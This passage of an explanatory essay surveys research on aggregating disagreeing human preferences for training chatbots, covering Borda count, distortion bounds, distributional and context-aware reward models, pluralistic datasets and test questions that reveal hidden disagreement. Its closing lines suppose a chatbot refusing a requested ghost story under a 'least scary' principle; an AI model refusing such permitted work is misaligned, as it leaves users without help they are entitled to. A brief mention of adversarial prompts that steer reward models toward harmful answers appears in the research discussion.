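Without C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, but B wins when C is included, even though nobody ranks C first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two equally large groups of raters compare three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help. The paper shows that the same problem affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains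 the chatbot on raters' choices without a separate reward model.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% pretended that B was the worst answer, A would win with 1.2 points, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B.

### Whether the compromise is a fault

B may well be the right choice here, since it is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Whether B is best on average depends on how strongly people feel, which their choices don't show. Suppose the 60% would rate A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 points, and the 40% would rate them at 0, 10 and 9. B then averages 9.4 points and A only 6. But if the 60% rate B at 1, almost as low as C, B's average falls to 4.6 and A is best.

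The raters make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that RLHF does recover that ranking when hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind for every answer. Disagreement about warnings affects some answers much more than others, so it doesn't meet that condition.

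A compromise can also win when few people like it much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups who rate summaries. The first group gets 4 points from a long summary, 1 from a medium one and 0 from a short one. The second has the reverse preferences, and the third gets 1 point from a medium summary and 0 from the others. Long and short summaries average 1.33 points each, and medium ones average only 1. But if each rater chooses between pairs of summaries according to the Bradley-Terry formula, medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other lengths and rank first.

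Borda count can also harm a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the students who rate it come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little reading but leaves poorer students without advice they need to afford college.

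### How much average utility is at risk

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate a method's distortion, which they define as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with scores equal to their own utilities times β. With a larger β, raters more reliably choose the answer they prefer. When β = 5, a rater who gets a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99% of the time.

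If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β = 5. The proof relies on cases like the following. About 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.1 from each of the other answers and nothing from the special one. The special answer averages 0.2 and the others 0.08, but it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the slight preference of the many cancels the strong preference of the few. All the answers look tied, so a developer can only guess.

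RLHF's worst case is worse than this minimum. For β = 5, Gölz and colleagues can guarantee only that its distortion is at most about 6.4, and that bound assumes training can change the chatbot freely. Developers usually keep the chatbot close to the original model, in which case RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with β.

An alternative called Nash learning achieves the minimum of 2.5 in both settings. It chooses a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mix. In the example with warnings, it picks A, with or without C. Despite this good worst case, it isn't always the better method. If the 60% like B almost as much as A, Nash learning still picks A, and people average 6 points instead of 9.4. The bounds also don't measure how much utility real chatbots lose.

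### What a choice leaves out

A 60–40 result looks the same whether 60% of raters always choose A or every rater chooses A 60% of the time. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two, because all raters would repeat their choices in the first case but only about 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) would in the second. A developer might offer a split population a setting to choose between the two answers, but people who waver between them may not need one.

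Real raters are somewhere between perfectly consistent and random, so some of what looks like conflict between people is indecision. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their preference stayed the same in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we would expect that rate if everyone picked their own favourite 80% of the time. The researchers then tested models only on pairs where a participant had called one answer "much better", because judgments of "slightly better" were too inconsistent. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read the answers, raters who went back and forth between two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters.

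Some disagreement between annotators reflects real differences in what they want. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared texts by different models, and any two of them agreed barely more than half the time. Yet they agreed unanimously when one text was clearly better, and for six of the seven, the overall choice tended to follow the one quality that mattered most to that person, such as narrative clarity or emotional immediacy. The evidence would be stronger if they had judged the same texts twice, since people may adjust their ratings of particular qualities to fit a choice they have already made.

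Large preference datasets rarely contain many judgments per person. By January 2024, LMArena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how often each user would have to compare the same two models on the same task before a developer could rank the models by average utility. With the simplest method, the number of repeats grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' averages, so a gap 100 times smaller requires 10,000 times as many repeats. With the paper's better methods, the number grows only with log(1/Δ), and the paper proves that no method can improve on this. One of these methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a small, fixed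 number on average.

These results depend on every repeat being a fresh judgment, but a rater who remembers an earlier choice may stick to it. Repetition also can't show why a rater chose an answer. Someone who picks the same short answer ten times might like its plain words or its lack of warnings.

Even a little information about who made each choice is useful. Shirali and colleagues found that they could partly correct DPO if every comparison came with another by the same rater. They then looked at the ideal case, in which every type of user judges every pair of answers. They found a way to train a chatbot directly on these judgments that would eventually find the best answers on average, but it learns only from pairs on which all the types agree. They proved that no such method can use the other pairs, which show what people disagree about. Developers can avoid this limit by training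 a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this takes more resources.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of one. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If a's mean is 1 point higher than b's, a wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. In another version, the model gives a probability to each score on a fixed list.

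The method was tested on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The models weren't told which instruction applied. The test measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. For the bell-curve version of the method, this share was 0.89 with only the helpfulness data, 0.77 with only the harmlessness data and 0.53 with both, so the method detected the missing context.

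The distributions also made the reward model safer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. When the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its distribution, using the fixed list of scores, the rate fell to 13%. The model's accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

A wide distribution suggests that raters differ, but it doesn't show what they want. It also can't distinguish between the two explanations of a 60–40 result, because the method treats a person's own inconsistency as hidden context. Judging answers by the low end of the distribution favours those that nobody strongly dislikes. That is sensible for dangerous requests, but in the example with warnings it would pick B again, even if most people found B almost useless.

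*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sorts the many later models of this kind into those that learn a mean and a variance, those that use a list of categories, and those that combine several reward models. Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of a bell-curve model, since multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper's method adds rough labels for individual answers, such as "good", "normal" or "bad", but these come from another model, so they add no information about what the raters wanted.

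### Stating the context

A developer can also add the missing information to the data. In the example with warnings, a reward model given this information can choose B for users who want to keep the warnings and A for users who want the least to read, without compromising between the two.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues tested whether reward models could use context. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 examples in which each pair of answers came with two contexts that reversed the preference. For a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context called for verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other for the effect on the food industry. A model that ignores the context can do no better than chance. Models at the time often gave it too little weight, but a small model trained on these examples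 did better than GPT-4 Turbo.

A reward model's error is provably at most the sum of two parts: the error in scoring answers when the context is known and the error from getting the context wrong. Once a model scores well in a known context, the remaining task is to identify the context. Experiments suggested that a model could infer a useful user profile from 16 to 32 choices. However, the examples were deliberately made easy to judge, and a real rater's context may be harder to put into a sentence.

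Asking raters to tick a reason is cheaper but gives less information. *Tracing How Annotators Think* gave its raters five options: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful and other. The link between the reasons raters ticked and whether they agreed just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Ticking "more concise" also doesn't show what the rater was glad to see cut, just as asking for "shorter" doesn't.

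### Whether the answers differ in ways people care about

People's choices between answers can reveal a want only if some of the answers satisfy it and others don't. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, checked whether models offer enough variety. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. For most prompts, one was a model's ordinary answer, and the researchers had selected the other three: a balanced answer and two that reflected opposite values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving.

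People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and personal freedom, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Four ordinary answers from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one that stressed economic or physical security 30% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60% and 53%.

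The researchers then trained models to favour particular values, using prompts from PRISM. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers beat the originals only about half the time, compared with about 70–90% of the time for those trained on the more varied sets. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but it didn't test whether real users were happier.

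Meta used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It has several features that help to separate wants:

- At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, while PRISM has one rater per prompt.
- The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.
- For 44% of the comparisons, participants explained their choice in their own words.

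A developer can see where people disagree, whether a person's choices follow a pattern, and often the reason they gave. But the answers differ mainly in the values they express, so the developer may learn little from the choices about other wants, such as fewer warnings.

### Finding the reasons in the data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the qualities that raters respond to in Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, LMArena and three other datasets. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network to find 32 features that tend to distinguish one answer from another, about four of which apply to any given pair of answers. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

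Some of the datasets conflict. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A developer who merges the two datasets without recording where each comparison came from creates hidden context.

In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability had little to do with those prompts. The choices could easily be misread as hostility to environmentalism, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A chatbot trained on these choices might learn to avoid the subject even when a user needs to hear about it.

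The raters' written explanations offer a more direct check, because the method never used them. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four features found in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from those that didn't apply. So the features often correspond to reasons that people give, though some of the matches must be due to chance. Explanations are also imperfect evidence, since people often struggle to say why they chose something.

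Most people in the Community Alignment dataset preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's preferred format improved predictions by up to 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small, but a developer can personalize format without also tailoring answers to people's politics.

### Inferring groups of raters

Some researchers think developers should stop looking for a single ranking. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for treating disagreement as information and recommends, among other methods, looking for hidden types of user. The case for a single model is that developers often don't know a user's type, and that a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste, as Shirali and colleagues point out.

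*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns several scoring functions shared by all raters and gives each rater a set of weights that add up to 1, rather than sorting people into separate groups. For example, one function might reward brevity and another might reward warnings. Someone who mostly wants less to read could have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and someone who wants short answers with warnings could have 0.5 and 0.5. The method doesn't name the functions, so a person still has to work out what each one rewards.

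Methods that look for groups can't always identify them from short rankings. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and two equally large groups. In one population, the groups' rankings are A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C. In another, they are A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. If each rater ranks only two or three of the answers, both populations produce the same data. The developer can see that half of the raters prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, but not whether they are the same people. If A and B differ in their warnings and C and D in whether they use lists, the developer can't tell whether the people who dislike warnings also prefer lists.

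Li and colleagues show that, for the type of model they use, k groups can't always be identified unless each ranking contains at least 2k answers. In a simulation, methods that used pairs of answers did no better than guessing when there were three or four groups. The researchers therefore generate extra answers and assume that raters would have ranked them last. On datasets with known groups, this improved grouping accuracy by an average of 43.7% over simpler methods.

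The extra positions are assumptions rather than judgments, although when the researchers checked with a scoring model, over 81% of the generated answers did score below the existing ones. Recovering known groups also doesn't show that members of a newly discovered group want the same thing. They may have responded to the same feature for different reasons, as people can when they vote for the same statement on Polis.

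### Asking people whether the inferences are right

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked individuals to confirm inferences about themselves. In one experiment, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and in another, 449 chose between films. A language model had suggested reasons for such choices and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. Each person made 20 choices, from which a program estimated what mattered to them.

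The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the task. In the first, people only made choices. In the other two, they also saw three inferred preferences after each choice. People in the second version could keep or remove each preference, while those in the third could change its strength on a five-level scale. The table shows the change in the program's accuracy at predicting choices it hadn't learned from.

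| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| People also keep or remove inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| People also change the strength of inferences | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

People's corrections improved the predictions in three of the four cases, so the inferences were partly wrong and people could often correct them. Predictions got slightly worse for film viewers who kept or removed inferences, but that drop could be due to chance. Those viewers still clearly preferred the profile based on their corrections to the one without them.

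People can therefore prefer one description of what they want over another even when it predicts their choices no better. The same caution applies to the participants in the moral graph study who felt that their merged cards represented them. Films and dilemmas may also be easier to describe than chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness and clarity, but these captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for the dilemmas and films. They didn't test the chatbot dimensions with participants.

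Inferred groups need a similar test. A developer could form groups from half of each rater's choices, then ask the rater to pick between a description of their own group and one of another group, shown in random order. If raters usually pick their own, and the description they pick predicts the other half of their choices, the group probably reflects something they want. If they pick both equally often, the method has found a pattern in their choices that they don't recognise.

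## Test questions that expose hidden disagreement

Colleagues can ask each other what they mean and still leave a meeting with different ideas of what they agreed to do. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it." The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models. But the client's code uses the original Torch, an older tool for a different programming language, and that is what the lead meant.

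Most software for spotting misunderstandings looks for signs such as hesitation or contradiction. The Torch conversation has neither, because both people think they have understood. Asking them whether they disagree doesn't help either. Neither knows that they mean different programs, so both will say they agree. People also tend to overestimate how many others think as they do, as Marti and colleagues found even for words like "penguin".

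### How the test questions work

Liu and colleagues ask people about the work instead of asking whether they agree. A language model reads the transcript and each person's role, then writes a few multiple-choice questions. For the Torch conversation, one question might be which program the engineer should install first. Each person answers alone, and if they choose different options, they have a disagreement to discuss. Fixed options make the answers easy to compare. With the open-ended follow-ups in Anthropic's interviews, somebody would have to judge whether two differently worded answers meant the same thing.

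The researchers define the hidden disagreements in a conversation τ as a set. Let I be the issues the conversation leaves people to act on. For each issue ι in I, let cᵢ(ι) be what person i would commit to doing about it afterwards. This depends on what everyone said, but also on the person's role, private goals and unstated assumptions. If the conversation ends in apparent agreement, the set is

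M(τ) = {ι ∈ I : cᵢ(ι) ≠ cⱼ(ι) for some i ≠ j}

It contains every issue on which at least two people would do different things. In the Torch conversation, this includes which program to learn.

The definition covers what people would do, not why. Both groups in Mongin's example would commit to building the bridge, so the bridge itself wouldn't be in the set. Asking what to do next, such as whether to limit how many foreign traders use it, might reveal their conflict.

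### Results on invented conversations

The researchers needed conversations with known hidden disagreements to score the method. GPT-5.4 invented pairs of colleagues, gave each pair two to four conflicting assumptions, and wrote conversations in which neither person mentioned the conflicts. The test used 300 of these conversations. Gemini 3 Flash played each colleague and answered the questions using that person's private assumptions. GPT-5.4 then rejected differences between their answers that came from poor wording, repeated an earlier question, or concerned something the colleagues had already debated.

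In one conversation, a product manager and a data scientist agree to reduce the "redundant output" of a system that detects insider trading. The manager means separate cases that give analysts the same information, while the data scientist means repeated links in the underlying data. A model the researchers trained for the task wrote five questions about this conversation. Four of the questions revealed the four planted disagreements, one each, and the fifth was a repeat.

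Precision is the share of questions that reveal a planted disagreement, here 4/5 = 0.8. Recall is the share of planted disagreements that the questions reveal, here 4/4 = 1. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8 = 0.89. Precision excludes questions that reveal a real disagreement nobody planted, so they don't affect the score.

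The table shows average F1 scores. In the first column, the models only listed the disagreements they suspected. In the last column, they wrote test questions after seeing everyone's private goals and assumptions.

| Model | Asked directly | Test questions | Test questions with private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2% | 49.5% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 43.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 28.0% | 75.8% |
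| Qwen3-8B after training | – | 51.8% | – |

Test questions improved the scores of all nine models that the researchers tried with and without them, by 13.5 points on average. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, first on useful questions from GPT-5.4 and then by rewarding it for question sets with a high F1 score. After this training it scored higher than GPT-5.4, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

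The judge's verdicts are another reason to distrust that lead. In both of the paper's worked examples, the judge accepted the trained model's question but rejected GPT-5.4's question about the same planted disagreement, on the grounds that the colleagues had already revealed it. Whether they had revealed it depends on the conversation, so this objection should have applied equally to both questions.

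The last column suggests that the main obstacle is missing information. Given the private assumptions, even the untrained small model did far better than GPT-5.4 did without them. Current models are stronger than GPT-5.4 and may guess better, but some assumptions don't show up in a transcript. In one conversation, two colleagues agreed on an "internal pilot" of an investment strategy, but one meant a simulated portfolio and the other meant investing the firm's own money. The trained model's questions didn't reveal this difference.

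Looking for ambiguous words isn't enough. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the four most ambiguous expressions in each conversation and write questions about them, its score fell to 9.7%. Its answer options were often so general that both people's interpretations fit the same one. Only 24.2% of the planted disagreements were about what a term meant. The annotators who searched Signal and Mastodon requests for ambiguous text could have missed many other kinds of differences.

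### Simulated participants

When the researchers repeated a sample of the questions five times, about 97% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers matched its most common answer to the same question. This consistency shows that it kept to its role, but not that real people with the same assumptions would have given those answers.

Simulated people may also be too easy to satisfy. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents represented simulated members of the public and drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. In 1,000 discussions, the agents always agreed at the first opportunity, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the wording. When the researchers then asked for something more concrete, a budget divided among four priorities, the results varied more. An organisation that tested a vague statement on simulated supporters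 could easily conclude that they all wanted the same thing.

### Results in real meetings

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on 18 real meetings with 43 people, mostly about research and software. Three models each wrote questions from the transcripts. Participants answered all the questions without knowing which model had written each one. They then saw where their answers differed and marked whether each difference was a genuine disagreement the meeting hadn't resolved. The trained model's questions revealed 2.89 such disagreements per meeting.

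That figure counts a disagreement if at least one participant confirmed it. Stricter rules give lower numbers:

| Who had to confirm the disagreement | Trained model | GPT-5.4 | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one participant | 2.89 | 1.89 | 1.67 |
| A majority | 1.89 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| Everyone | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The researchers prefer the loosest rule because sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation will recognise the disagreement. But the participants had already seen that their answers differed, so a disagreement that some of them still didn't consider genuine may not have mattered much. The 1.22 disagreements per meeting that everyone confirmed is a safer estimate, and it is still more than one in an average of 35 minutes.

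In these meetings, only 18.1% of the confirmed disagreements were about what a term meant. The most common kind, at 31.9%, was about how to judge whether the group had achieved its goal.

The sample is small, and people who volunteer their meetings for research may not be typical. The participants had already worked together on the task, so strangers who vote for the same feature might differ more. The study didn't follow the teams to see whether the disagreements would have caused problems. As with interviews, some of the disagreements may not have existed until the question came up.

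The researchers didn't simply ask any group of participants whether they disagreed, so the meetings don't show how much better the test questions are. They made that comparison with teams of AI agents solving puzzles in which each agent knew only some of the facts. Teams that only discussed the puzzles solved 24.6% of them. Asking the agents to look for remaining disagreements led to more discussion every time, but raised the success rate only to 26.2%. The trained model's questions raised it to 35.4%.

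### One message, two wants

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied identical messages from people who want opposite responses. For example, someone tells a chatbot, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Just before this, the sender has either said that they rarely share what they make but are proud of this one, or asked for blunt criticism. Kwon wrote 120 such messages about 60 objects, with eight ways of expressing each want.

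Kwon trained a simple classifier to identify what the sender wanted, using a model's internal activity just before the reply. The classifier was right every time on all six models, even for phrasings it hadn't seen. A classifier that used only the words in the message was right 46–48% of the time, no better than guessing. The models therefore represented what the sender wanted, not just particular words.

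Their replies were less reliable. When the sender wanted recognition, three of the models gave it without unrequested feedback only 57–65% of the time, while the other three did so 82–93% of the time. For one of the weaker models, an explicit instruction about what the sender wanted raised the rate from 65% to 93%. A vague instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" seemed to lower it, to 45%.

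The models were small and the messages were invented, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots. But the experiment suggests that a developer who uses a model to sort requests should tell it which wants to look for. It also shows why the surrounding text matters, because both senders wrote the same sentence about the birdhouse.

### Extending the method to a popular request

Liu and colleagues tested conversations. Their method could be extended to requests with thousands of supporters, though they did not try this. A developer would write concrete cases in which the possible readings of the request lead to different results, show them to a sample of its supporters, and count the answers for each reading.

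Suppose a chatbot answers a question about how to descale a kettle with instructions, an explanation and a warning, all at some length. The developer could offer people who voted for "shorter answers" three replacements:

| Replacement | What it cuts |
|---|---|
| Boil equal parts vinegar and water, leave it for an hour, then rinse. It works because the acid in the vinegar dissolves the limescale. | The warning |
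| Boil equal parts vinegar and water, leave it for an hour, then rinse. | Everything but the instructions |
| Boil equal parts vinegar and water, wait an hour, rinse. Acid dissolves limescale. Never mix vinegar with bleach. | Only unnecessary words |

Each person would rate each replacement as better than the original (+1), about the same (0) or worse (−1). Rating every replacement is more useful than choosing one, because someone who is tired of warnings might like both of the first two. The ratings would also replace the invented numbers in the table about the 100 users. Showing people finished answers avoids the overly general options that GPT-5.4 wrote, and a space for comments would let them describe an interpretation the developer hadn't thought of.

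If 5% of supporters read a request differently from the rest, a random group of three will include at least one of them about 14% of the time, and a random group of 100 will include at least one more than 99% of the time. With a large group, the developer can assume that somebody disagrees, so counting how many do matters more than it would in a meeting.

A small sample is enough for a rough answer. If the true shares are 40%, 35% and 25%, the developer could estimate each to within about 10 percentage points by asking a random sample of 100 supporters. That would show that no reading has a majority, but not which one is most common. To tell 40% from 35% with reasonable confidence, the developer would need to ask about 1,150 people.

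A single case could also mislead, because people may care about a warning about carbon monoxide but not one about vinegar. Several cases would show whether a person's answers follow a pattern. With three cases, someone who picks a favourite at random would have only a one in nine chance of choosing the same kind of cut in all of them.

Test cases can reveal different purposes as well as different meanings, if the purposes lead to different choices. OpenAI could have asked people who wanted to keep GPT-4o whether they would accept a new model with the same style but no memory of their earlier conversations. Those who mainly liked the style might have said yes, while those who valued their working history with GPT-4o would probably have said no.

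For broad requests, asking people to divide a budget may work better than asking them to judge cases. Anthis and colleagues measure how similar two budgets are by adding up the differences between them, halving the total and subtracting it from 100. Suppose two people both want AI companies and governments to "protect privacy". One gives 70% of the budget to limiting government surveillance, 10% to consent for the use of personal data, and 10% to each of two other priorities. The other gives 70% to consent and 10% to each of the rest. The similarity is 100 − (60 + 60)/2 = 40, although both endorsed the same statement. But a budget makes people compete for money even when a decision-maker could satisfy them all. For example, a setting for the length of answers might satisfy both people who want short answers and people who want long ones.

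### What public-input projects have tried

No public-input project appears to have taken one popular request and counted how many supporters meant each thing by it. The closest is *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested a website in two university classes. Students used the site to write rules on the use of AI in their coursework. They could add concrete cases, vote on whether to allow each one, and record whether a rule allowed it, forbade it or was ambiguous. They saw other people's votes on a case only after casting their own.

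The site separated disagreement about a rule's wording from disagreement about what to do. If most students wanted to allow a case but the rule was ambiguous about it, the site suggested clarifying the rule. If most were unsure whether to allow the case, the site made no suggestion, because they needed to discuss it first.

Kuo and colleagues randomly gave half of each class a version without these features. In the groups with cases, 14 of 19 rules won majority support in one class and 8 of 11 in the other. In the groups without cases, the figures were 7 of 31 and 7 of 19. The groups without cases wrote more rules, so in the second class both groups had almost the same number of rules with majority support. The full version also included AI assistants that suggested cases and wording, so the cases may not explain all of the difference.

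In a group without cases, a rule that treated AI as "a tool, not a substitute" won by 16 votes to 0. It allowed AI for research but not as a replacement for critical thinking. The 16 students might still disagree about whether AI may outline an essay. Even the full version wouldn't count how many students read the rule each way, because each case has a single label for what the rule implies, and anyone who reads the rule differently can change that label.

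*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) could also help with writing the cases. The researchers asked 20 legal experts what details should affect a chatbot's answers to legal questions. They then used GPT-4 to vary those details, for example by changing whether a game company's advertisers also collect its users' data. They proposed having the public judge possible answers to each version. This would show which details change people's judgments, but not what people meant by an earlier request.

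*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) comes closer in format, but it consulted 17 experts instead of the public. The experts compared nine pairs of contrasting versions of disputed principles. For each pair, they chose the version they supported or said that both mattered, depending on context. For "emotional support", the choice was between an AI that recognises stress and refers the student to a person, and one that provides the support itself.

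Testing a statement this way could break up a useful agreement, because vague drafting can help lawmakers agree, as He and colleagues note. But concrete cases can also make agreement easier. Sunstein observed agreement about particular cases in legal disputes, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes AI alignment research that relies on the same kind of agreement. The greater support for rules in Kuo and colleagues' study is consistent with this.

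Anthropic could have asked participants test questions before training a model on its public constitution. For example, it could have asked those who supported the "least scary" principle whether a chatbot should tell a ghost story on request. The answers would have shown how many of them wanted the chatbot to refuse.
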